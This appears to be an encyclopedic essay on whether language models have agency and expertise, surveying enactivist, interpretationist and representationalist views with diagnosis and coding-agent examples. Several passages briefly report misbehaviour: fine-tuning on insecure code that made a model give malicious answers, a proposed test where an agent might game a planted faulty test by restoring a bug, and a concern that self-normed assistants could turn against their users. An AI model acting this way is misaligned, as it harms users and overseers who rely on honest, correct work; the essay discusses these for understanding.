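# Whether large language models have agency and latent expertise, and how they compare with human experts

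## What is being asked about language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that the leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. They also note that researchers disagree sharply about the same system, with some seeing intelligence in it and others seeing a pattern-matching device whose fluency misleads its users.

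This disagreement involves two questions. The question of agency is whether anything in these systems has beliefs and acts for goals of its own. The question of expertise is whether the systems have the knowledge and skill of, say, a physician, or only produce text that resembles what a physician would write. Both are hard to state well because "the model", "agent", "expert" and "latent" each have more than one meaning, and a claim that is true under one meaning can be false under another.

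### How the systems work

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units carries a number, its weight, and training adjusts these numbers. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a language model should assign a high probability to "be" as the next token. During training on text that often runs to trillions of words, an algorithm changes the model's weights to bring its predictions closer to the token that came next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

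This first stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore add post-training. They typically train the network further on example prompts with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in the first stage, and post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

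Researchers have to study a trained language model to find out whether it can reason or hold beliefs, because its training objective doesn't settle the question. A common argument is that because developers trained the network to predict tokens, that is all it does, and it therefore cannot reason or believe anything. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out post-training, and the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does.

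Developers can also place a model inside a larger program. The program passes the model's output to tools such as a search engine, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again, until the task ends. Stored notes can carry information from one session to the next. Engineers call such a system an LLM agent, though it may or may not have agency.

In ordinary use, a language model's weights stay fixed and are the same for every user, while its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text, differ from one conversation to the next. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates how much information the activations carry. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each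 link carries 128 numbers. The paper also cites an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" appeared in the activations before the model had written any of the second line, and it then steered the line towards that word. The paper compares this representation to an intention. The weights make such a plan possible in any conversation, but this particular plan existed only in the activations of one conversation. Similarly, general knowledge of medicine would have to be stored in the weights, while an intention to answer a particular patient could exist only in the activations.

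### Four things that "the model" can mean

| What "the model" refers to | What it consists of | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers that training fixed | Until developers train the network again |
| One conversation | The weights at work on one transcript, with the activations this produces | As long as the exchange continues |
| The persona | A character with fairly stable traits and values | It can recur in many conversations, and it can break off in the middle of one |
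| The LLM agent | A model together with its loop, tools and memory | As long as someone keeps its files and runs it |

The case for agency is weakest for the weights. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives against treating the weights as the individual that a user talks to: they are an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, they do not change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The same weights can generate the words of a careful physician or of a conspiracy theorist, so attributing one set of beliefs and goals to them does little to help predict their output. These reasons do not count against the weights holding medical knowledge, since an encyclopedia holds knowledge even though it is unchanging and has no goals.

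Behaviour is more consistent within a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with "quasi-agents", virtual entities that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are bound to the memory thread of a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the lasting conversation partner as an illusion. His reason, quoted by Keeling and Street (2026) in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, is that one step of a conversation may run in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, with only a written record to connect them. In support of Chalmers, the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* relates the analogy of the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which also runs on many machines around the world.

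Beckmann and Butlin think that Birch overlooks the activations. When a second machine running the same weights takes over a conversation, it normally reprocesses the transcript and produces almost exactly the same internal states, including any plan in progress. When the service switches to a different model, the new network produces different states, and the plan to end on "rabbit" may disappear. They conclude that a conversation that switches models hosts two minds in succession, where Chalmers would count one thread, so even "one conversation" is ambiguous.

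Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that the same persona can appear in different systems, and that one system can persist while its persona changes. A user who recognises Claude's manner in a reply has therefore not identified the system that produced it. Whether a persona can be an agent also depends on what it means for a model to take one on. *Fictionalism about Personas* lists three answers: the model really has the persona's mental states, the model simulates the persona, or the persona is a fictional character that the model generates.

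An LLM agent's goal may be in a text file. *OpenClaw*, a program for running such agents, stores each agent's character in identity files and places them at the start of every prompt. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network whose only members are AI agents, found that agents set up this way had distinct voices and kept to their preferred topics. In the formal model of *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent "focused on privacy" has that trait at a given moment only if words about privacy are in the context the network is about to process. Having such words in the context may still not be enough to maintain the trait. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that, after researchers removed the system-level instructions that anchored a persona, the conversation history could either sustain the persona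 or destabilise it.

One can therefore consistently deny that the weights are an agent, doubt whether the persona is one, and accept that an LLM agent working through a week's travel bookings has agency in some modest sense.

### Agency, from the minimal to the demanding

Agency is the capacity to act for goals of one's own. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat it as seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, expecting outcomes, deciding, planning, learning from mistakes and acting without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a little, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Programs that only classify images or predict protein structures do not usually count as agents, because they take no action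 beyond the prediction.

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three levels of agency at a symposium. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour and some adaptation to the environment. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to examine one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons.

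Stricter accounts focus on the words "of one's own". *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) defines an agent as a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, because what the cat does next depends on what that particular cat has learned over its life. It is not up to a Mars rover whether it explores. The most demanding standard, autonomous agency, requires a system to maintain itself and generate its own norms. Xabier Barandiaran defended a standard of this kind at the symposium, arguing that living organisms meet it and current AI systems do not. Sebo warned there against holding machines to a stricter test than people, whose goals also come partly from biology and upbringing.

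Whether language models are conscious is a further question. Millière and Buckner hold that limited agency would not entail consciousness, although some philosophers think agency requires it.

### Expertise, and three senses of "latent"

As a working definition, expertise is the ability to do reliably what people otherwise need long training to do. Reliability is the important part of this definition. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is how a system does on a given test, from competence, which is its underlying ability. Millière and Buckner describe how performance can overstate or understate competence. A model can score well because the test questions were in its training data, or badly because an incidental feature of the test got in the way.

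A model may have an ability and still fail a test of it, so people speak of latent expertise, which is expert knowledge or skill that a model has but does not show in its ordinary answers. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show it. "Latent" covers three different situations.

- **Stored but not expressed.** The weights contain what the task needs, but ordinary use does not bring it out.
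- **Expressible with the right prompt.** The model gives a poor answer to a plain question and a good one when the question comes with, for instance, an instruction to compare several diagnoses first.
- **Learnable with little further training.** No prompt works, but a short course of training does. Someone who speaks Italian can learn Spanish quickly, and still does not speak Spanish yet.

In practice, it is difficult to distinguish abilities a model has already stored from those it can learn. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to 50% of a set of general questions, compared with 0% for versions trained on secure code. Training on code could hardly have taught it to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the weights already contained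 the ability to give such advice and that the training made it accessible. Researchers have also produced similar changes without any training, by adding to the activations along a single direction, which supports this inference. A short training run can therefore make an existing ability accessible or create a new one, and better answers after training are not enough to tell which has happened.

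### An example: naming a rare disease

Suppose a user tells a language model about a 30-year-old man who has had burning pain in his hands and feet since childhood, sweats very little, and has small dark-red spots on his skin and protein in his urine. The model correctly answers "Fabry disease", a rare inherited disorder.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, would say that the reply is an act. In Millière and Buckner's summary of their argument, people say quite literally that the system answered the question, and they have the same grounds for saying so as they would with a human. Answering makes sense only as the action of something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies calling the reply an answer also justifies attributing those states to the system. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue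 that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that a language model cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, the reply has no literal meaning, and it is hard to see how it could be a diagnosis.

A less theoretical way to judge whether a system has agency is to ask what it would do next. A single reply is close to what an image classifier does. But an LLM agent with access to hospital records might order an enzyme test, drop Fabry disease as a candidate when the result is normal, and look for another explanation. It would be choosing its outputs for what they contribute to finding the diagnosis. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whom Millière and Buckner cite, treats sensitivity to this "instrumental value" as the mark of an agent. The system would still fail stricter tests of agency because its goal came from the hospital.

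Whether the reply shows expertise is a separate question, and one correct answer is weak evidence of it. A better test would present the same case in a patient's everyday words, leave out the skin spots, or change one finding so that a more common disease fits better. It would also include cases that nobody had published when training ended. A model that gets nearly all of these right, including those where the answer is not Fabry disease, has expertise in the working sense.

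The model might also be reproducing the ending of a published case report from its training data that matches the description, in which case the reply would be neither an act nor a sign of expertise. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are such machines, because the models demonstrably produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount. But models do memorise some passages word for word, and any one impressive answer could be among them.

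### Why the two questions belong together

On some accounts, only an agent can be an expert. At the symposium, Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, argued that human judgement involves more than producing appropriate outputs, because the person judging is accountable for the judgement and can justify and defend it. If expertise requires this kind of judgement, a system that is not an agent cannot be an expert on Fabry disease, however often it is right.

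Other accounts of expertise require only that an expert be a reliable source. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil observe that people rely on machines but do not trust them as they trust other people. A physician could rely on a model's diagnosis as she relies on a blood test. People already call some machines experts. Chai and Railton cite the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who wrote that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had become the expert on the structure of the game. They add that AlphaZero learned from the results of its own actions, so the example shows less clearly that a system can become an expert without any agency.

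The two questions also share much of their evidence. If a model's answer changes from "Fabry disease" to "lupus" when the case is reworded, that is a reason to doubt both that it has a stable belief about the patient and that it can diagnose the disease.

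## The view that language models are tools without agency

Some philosophers and social scientists hold that a language model is a tool, perhaps an unusual and powerful one, that does not act because it has no goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) defend this view in *Transforming Agency* without belittling what the models can do. They even reject the label "stochastic parrot", which critics use for a system that recombines words without understanding them, partly because real parrots are agents.

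Barandiaran and Almendros grant that some theories of mind count language models as agents fairly easily, such as those on which thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations of the world. A language model can infer from a forecast of rain that it would be wise to take an umbrella. But they object that a system's output is not an action just because the system produced it. When the wind pushes someone towards a bicycle, that person isn't acting, as they would be if they reached for it. They account for the difference with enactivism, a tradition that explains minds through the self-maintaining activity of living bodies.

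### Three conditions for autonomous agency

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions of agency from software engineering, robotics, philosophy and psychology. They found that the definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They developed this idea into three conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for autonomous agency. Individuality means that the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings. Normativity means that this self-maintenance gives the system its own standards of what is good or bad for it. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its interactions with its surroundings and adjusts them to meet those standards.

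A bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sugar meets all three conditions. It has individuality because its metabolism keeps making the molecules it consists of, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It has normativity because it would fall apart if this process stopped, so sugar is good for it and a poison that damages the membrane is bad, whether or not anyone is watching. It has interactional asymmetry because it changes its movement to reach the sugar and then absorbs it. If a current had carried it to the same place, it would not have acted. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point about a hospital patient, who does not act when a nurse does something that serves his goals.

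One argument for this view is that a language model lacks individuality. People build it and keep it running, and its outputs do nothing to produce or repair it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text that passes through the network, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

Barandiaran and Almendros also find no normativity in language models. Nothing a model writes puts its existence at risk, and training corrects its errors by a measure that the developers chose. As further evidence, they note that a model can often find the mistakes in its answer when a user asks, but otherwise carries on despite them. They mention elsewhere that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models, which weakens this evidence. Their main argument doesn't depend on it, because the standard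 that such a model applies to its own work still comes from training.

The evidence on interactional asymmetry is mixed. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and the network keeps no trace of the exchange afterwards. Barandiaran and Almendros compare its operation to rolling down a slope. However, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so its output partly determines what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros also claim that a model has no internal state, which is too strong. Claude's plan to rhyme on "rabbit" was an internal state, though such a plan does not outlast the conversation.

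### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model with no purposes of its own can produce purposeful-looking output because it is trained on text that people wrote to achieve their goals. People write recipes to get a cake, and physicians write treatment plans to make a patient well, so these texts are structured to lead to a goal. A model trained on them reproduces that structure, which makes its output "purpose-structured". Post-training then keeps the output within the range that people find acceptable, which makes it "purpose-bound". On this account, a model's treatment plan proceeds sensibly from symptoms to tests to drugs although nothing in the model is concerned with whether the patient recovers.

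Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks". The training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, came to about 200 billion words, or roughly two million books, and a user can question this collection in ordinary language. Their more technical term is "interlocutor automaton". An automaton carries out complicated operations without supervision, but it does not define its own identity or norms. The user partly imagines the conversation partner, as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend, but the model's replies come from outside the user's mind. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described such systems as agency without intelligence, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros call them collective intelligence without agency.

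### Why sampling might not be choosing

Keshet (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* through an argument about moral responsibility. The argument depends on intentionality, which philosophers use to mean the way a thought or sentence is about something. A person who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has a thought that means something to that person, and the person is mistaken if there is no dog. This is intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that reads 22°C also seems to be about something, but if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken, not mistaken. It has derived intentionality, which exists only because people built the thermometer and read it that way.

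Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer because they learn how words relate to other words but lack the contact with the world that could give those words meaning for the models themselves. Keshet extends this argument to models that also process images and sound, because studies find that they often rely on text and neglect the other input. Barandiaran and Almendros use the same distinction but describe several stages of derivation. In their account, a model gets its intentionality from its training text, which got it from human writers. A model that writes out intermediate steps then derives further text from its own derived text.

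Keshet then argues that only an agent that can commit itself to what it does deserves praise or blame. We can ask someone to answer for deliberately deceiving a friend, but not for knocking over a lamp during an epileptic seizure. To make a commitment, an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and regard the action as its own. According to Keshet, a language model meets neither condition, so its outputs are nobody's commitments, and the people who design, deploy and use it remain responsible for them.

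The title refers to the random draw that picks each token. Because of this draw, the same prompt can produce different answers, which can look like a choice between alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness makes an outcome unpredictable but doesn't mean that an agent chose it. The same applies to reasoning models that produce several solutions and keep one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising anything as a reason.

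Keshet is right that randomness is not authorship, but this supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and proponents of model agency don't locate it in the random draw. If a model deliberates, it does so in the computation that produces the probabilities. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn against judging a system by its basic mechanism, because one can also describe a human brain as a collection of mindless probabilistic processes.

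Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. Keshet describes prediction of human text and states that sampling plays no part in training. But in the reinforcement learning behind many reasoning models, the network generates its own attempts, and an algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely. Human text is therefore not the only source of the model's behaviour, although this training does not give the model commitments.

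The rest of Keshet's argument depends on the claim that models cannot own what they write. Keshet's example is a model that asserts in one context that people ought to keep promises and justifies breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, so the argument depends on the model's inability to reconcile its statements, and Keshet reports no test of this. Keshet's standard is also far higher than the enactivist one. A bacterium presumably does not regard its swimming as its own or answer for it, so it would fail Keshet's standard but meet the enactivist one. A system could therefore lack moral responsibility and still be an agent in the enactivist sense.

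A word may also be about something without its producer having a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe a proposal by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who builds on Ruth Millikan's theory that linguistic forms have functions. Grindrod argues that models produce words using a mapping between their internal states and the world, and that this is enough for the words to have intentionality. Freire and colleagues point out that this would not justify attributing mental states to the model.

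### Libraries, markets and other cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which she calls cultural technologies. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind, and regards language models as a new form of information retrieval. The comparison starts from what people use the models for and doesn't need a theory of life or moral responsibility.

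*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, because the models do more than store and retrieve information. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a single number and loses most of the detail, and no one needs to suppose that the market wants anything. A language model similarly condenses a huge body of human writing and lets people rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. People tend to treat such systems as agents because stories have always used invented characters to pass on information, and the paper calls chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

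They contrast this with humans and other animals, which perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and design new goals. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do so one day, but they think current models are fundamentally different and that making them larger will not change this. A later restatement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

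The comparison explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but the source of that knowledge cannot settle whether the model is an agent. A physician also gets most of her knowledge from books and teachers, and she is an agent. There is also evidence that machines can add to a culture as well as transmit it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. The program had learned the move by playing against itself. AlphaGo is not a language model, and a new move does not prove agency, but it does show that a trained network can produce more than a summary of what people have done.

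### The problem of invented names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the library view "bibliotechnism" and test it by asking how a model's words get their meaning. They first defend the view against an objection. Models write sentences nobody has written before, and if a model means nothing by them, it seems they should have no meaning.

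Lederman and Mahowald begin their defence by arguing that new sentences can have derivative meaning, the kind a photocopy has. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. A photocopy of that page also refers to him, even if the page blew into the machine by accident, because a causal chain connects the copy to the original. Similarly, a program might take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", replace the name with another from its records, and print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This new sentence is false but meaningful, since people supplied both the name and the rest of the sentence. A program that drew single words at random could also print a sentence by luck, but it would mean no more than letters formed by windblown sand. Language models differ from this second program because they write intelligible text as a result of learning from intelligible text.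 If developers had trained them on gibberish, they would presumably produce gibberish.

This works for old words in new combinations, but not for names that the model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre. Presumably no human writer had ever used it for him, so it cannot have inherited that reference from the training text. In a second task, a model names things that did not exist before it drew them. It draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names.

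A defender of the library view has to find a human intention somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look:

- The people who gave feedback during post-training might supply it. But they expect that models without this training could do the task nearly as well.
- The developers might supply it, as the makers of a thermometer do when it shows a temperature that no one has ever thought about. But then the same network would produce meaningful names if one team had built it as a chatbot, and meaningless ones if another had built it to measure the probability of sentences.
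- The user might supply it by asking for the name. But the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random generator had happened to produce the same prompt.
- The reader might supply it by understanding the name. They find this reply the most promising, though a reader can understand letters in the sand equally well.

They think it is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists credit a system with beliefs and intentions if these best explain its behaviour, so for them this is evidence that the model has intentions. Defenders of the library view can still deny that invented names mean anything, but then they must also deny that some text that looks perfectly meaningful means anything.

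The argument is stronger than the evidence behind it. Lederman and Mahowald report a single answer from GPT-4 and assume that models can do the picture task. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 had settled on anyone when it wrote the invented name. Much of the description also fits Saint-Just, an ally of Robespierre who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the same purge. Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that a model can keep such a secret, and suggest that readers ask ChatGPT to hold a number in mind and do sums with it. A researcher could stop the model just after the invented name and ask many times from that point who the person is. If the answers varied widely, the model probably had no one in particular in mind, and much of the connection to Robespierre would come from the reader who recognises him.

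### Does the standard make life a requirement?

A critic can object that the three conditions settle the question in advance. If an agent has to produce and sustain itself, then an agent is more or less a living thing, and the conclusion that language models are not agents adds nothing to the fact that they are not alive.

Enactivists reply that self-maintenance need not be metabolic. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a person's habits also form a network that sustains itself, because each habit shapes actions that strengthen it. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to write a good paper, and writing it keeps her a philosopher. The norms of such a network go beyond biological survival. Barandiaran and Almendros also leave room for a digital agent organised differently from today's models, and suggest that complexity on a large enough scale might produce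 new forms of agency.

So the conditions do not exclude machines by definition, but the examples that meet them are all organisms. The core that the 2009 paper found in existing definitions requires only that an agent do something "by itself" according to goals or norms. The robotic vacuum cleaner from Chai and Railton's account arguably does that, although it does not make or repair itself. Requiring self-production as well assumes that a goal belongs to a system only if something is at stake for the system, and people who reject that assumption have no reason to accept the bacterium as the standard.

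The reply about habits also makes the boundary less sharp than the verdict suggests. An LLM agent may write notes about its preferences, read them at the start of the next session, act on them and write new notes. Its behaviour then helps sustain a pattern that shapes its later behaviour, which is not true of the weights alone. But it seems to lack the precariousness of a living thing, since its files stay on the disk even if it does nothing to protect them.

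### Do memory, tools and self-prompting change the verdict?

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. He recovers some of his agency by leaving himself notes, photographs and instructions. An LLM agent's stored notes and tools serve a similar purpose. Engineers also have the model split a task into steps and evaluate its own work, or have several models check one another.

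These additions affect interactional asymmetry. A chatbot answers one message and stops, whereas an LLM agent may work through hundreds of steps from a single instruction, responding mostly to its own plans and the results of its own actions. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this moves the source of the interaction towards the model, and that such systems can partly escape their reactive nature.

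They nevertheless maintain that such a system is not a genuine agent, because it lacks individuality and norms of its own. Leonard's notes work for him because he already cares about something. This reply is consistent, but it means that performance on long tasks is not evidence for or against the enactivist verdict. Full asymmetry requires a system to regulate its interactions by its own norms, so a system without such norms cannot achieve it however long it runs unaided. Freire and colleagues offer a category for such systems, the "agentic tool", which pursues specified goals with some operational independence while people set its objectives and limits.

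### Does a goal from outside rule out agency?

Developers and users give a language model its goals. Human goals also come partly from outside, as Sebo pointed out, and evolution gave bacteria their need for sugar. If goals that came from outside didn't count toward agency, nothing would be an agent.

Barandiaran and Almendros can accept this. They write that an agent may obey commands and make external norms its own, though it must also be capable of revolt. On their account, whether a norm is the agent's own depends on the part it plays in the system now. A bacterium's need for sugar has a long evolutionary history, but the need is its own because its metabolism will stop without sugar. A trainee physician told to find the cause of a patient's pain gets the task from the hospital, and it becomes hers through its connection with her other plans and the kind of doctor she wants to be. If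 someone deletes the same task from an LLM agent's instructions, the agent carries on with whatever the new instructions contain and is no worse off.

This answers the objection about origins and makes part of the disagreement empirical. Post-training can give a model tendencies that persist even when a prompt pushes against them, and researchers can measure how strongly they persist. A model that maintained such a tendency despite contrary instructions would look more like something that had made an outside norm its own, though an enactivist would still ask what the model itself stood to lose if the norm failed. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the absence of this kind of agency may be an intended safety feature, since an assistant that can form its own norms can also turn against the people it works for.

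## The view that language models have beliefs and goals

Enactivists hold that a system has goals only if it has something to lose. Many philosophers use a less demanding standard, on which a system has beliefs and desires if it represents the world and acts on those representations to bring about some outcome. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply this standard to language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They conclude that the models represent the world, but leave open whether the models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires.

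### Two theories of belief and desire

Interpretationists look for the beliefs and desires that best explain a system's behaviour, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined each in terms of the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. For example, someone who takes an umbrella believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If she wanted to get wet, the same belief would lead her to leave the umbrella at home, so neither the belief nor the desire explains her action on its own.

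Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system "the intentional stance". We assume the system is a rational agent, work out what it believes and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system we can predict usefully and in great detail this way has beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly right, because error is possible only against a background of true belief. By this standard, a language model's false statement about a drug could express a mistaken belief only if most of what it says about drugs is correct.

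Representationalism, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, is the view that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent things and play the right causal role. A physician who believes that her patient has Fabry disease has a state in her brain that represents this, and that state leads her to order an enzyme test. On this view, two systems could behave identically even though only one has beliefs. Interpretationists consider such a state at most useful evidence of belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that under the intentional stance an explicit representation would perhaps be sufficient for belief, but not necessary.

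Interpretationists would therefore attribute beliefs and goals to a language model only if its behaviour were well organised, while representationalists would require it to have activations that stand for things and guide what it does.

### Five conditions on representation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state stand for something. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories and argue that the activations of language models meet each of them.

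- **Information.** The state must carry information about the world, as smoke does about fire. Dretske's strict version requires that P(fire | smoke) = 1 under normal background conditions, while looser versions require only that smoke makes fire more probable. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a given fact off the activations.
- **Causal efficacy.** The state must help to produce the system's behaviour, since a probe might find information that the network never uses. Researchers check this by changing the activations. If they edit the representation of "these" in "I ate these" from plural to singular, and "apple" then becomes more likely than "apples", the network was using that representation.
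- **Reasoning.** The state must affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. For example, people who judge whether an object is a mop give more weight to its structure and use than to the reason someone made it. GPT-4's judgements followed the same pattern, though the experimenters did not conclude that it had a causal model of mops.
- **Structural match.** Relations among the states must mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. After seeing examples of only some compass directions on a small grid, GPT-3 could label the others.
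- **Selection.** Some process must have kept the state because of what it tracks. Evolution kept the states that toads use to detect small, dark, moving objects because they helped toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps weights that reduce prediction error. Mutations are random and training adjustments are not, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters to whether a state has a function.

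Some of these conditions are easy to meet. A thermometer carries information, and any trained network, including a spam filter, has gone through a selection process. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robotic vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of the conditions, but argue that language models meet them more fully. The case for beliefs and goals therefore depends mostly on reasoning and structural match, where the results are mixed. For instance, a network that plays legal moves in the board game Othello may rely partly on thousands of narrow rules.

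Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to the objection that a model trained on text has no contact with the things the text is about. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both. A model's connection to cats is also indirect. Cats lead people to write about them, and this writing shapes the model. This reply works well against anyone who demands direct contact, but less well against Keshet, who would say that a barometer, like a thermometer, means something only to the people who read it.

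### From representing to acting

Something can represent the world without having goals, as a map of a city does. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation for them is that the model is pursuing a goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein first consider games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can reason strategically about other players. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it shows only that earlier text in a conversation affects later choices. Critics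 treat similar effects from irrelevant changes of wording as evidence against such reasoning.

Coding agents provide better evidence because they work through many steps and respond to failure. Suppose an online shop deducts each customer's discount twice, and its owner asks an LLM agent to fix this. The agent can read and edit the shop's code and run its tests, small programs that check whether the software works. A single desire, for the shop to charge the right price, could explain the whole session when combined with the following beliefs and intentions.

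| What the agent does | Belief that would explain it | Intention that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the files for "discount" | The fault is in the code that handles discounts | Find that code |
| Deletes a line in the checkout file | The basket file has already deducted the discount | Leave only one deduction |
| Runs the tests | The change may have broken something | Check the change |
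| Restores the line after a gift-card test fails, and deletes the deduction in the basket file | Gift-card orders skip the basket file, so they need the line in the checkout file | Remove the other deduction |
| Reports to the owner and stops | The shop now charges the right price | Tell the owner |

A rival explanation is that the model has learned how coding sessions usually go and continues this one the same way. This explanation predicts some of the steps just as well without attributing beliefs or desires to the model, because programmers normally run tests after a change and report when the tests pass.

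The rival explanation is weaker on the fourth step. Which deduction the agent should remove depends on how this shop's code works, and the same arrangement may not have appeared in any earlier session. The rival explanation can predict the agent's choice only if we add that the model keeps track of which orders pass through which file, which is very close to attributing a belief to the model.

The case for a desire is weaker, because a habit of continuing sessions towards a successful end might produce the same steps. Someone could check this by planting a faulty test that passes only if the shop deducts the discount twice. An agent that wanted the right price would question the test, while one that only wanted to pass the tests would bring back the double discount. If the agent's choice depended on trivial details in the owner's wording of the request, neither desire would explain it well.

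### When beliefs and desires improve the explanation

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that we have good reasons to view many AI systems as intentional agents. He defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. He does not require consciousness.

List follows Dennett's method but interprets its results differently. Dennett sometimes treats the success of the intentional stance as what makes something an agent, a view many people find too dependent on the observer. List treats that success as evidence that the agency is really there, just as physicists take the success of explanations based on gravity as evidence that gravity exists.

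A critic who replies that the system is just running an algorithm commits the redescription fallacy because, as List argues, one correct description of a system does not rule out another. This argument answers the objection, but it applies to any machine, so it gives no reason to think that a particular machine has beliefs.

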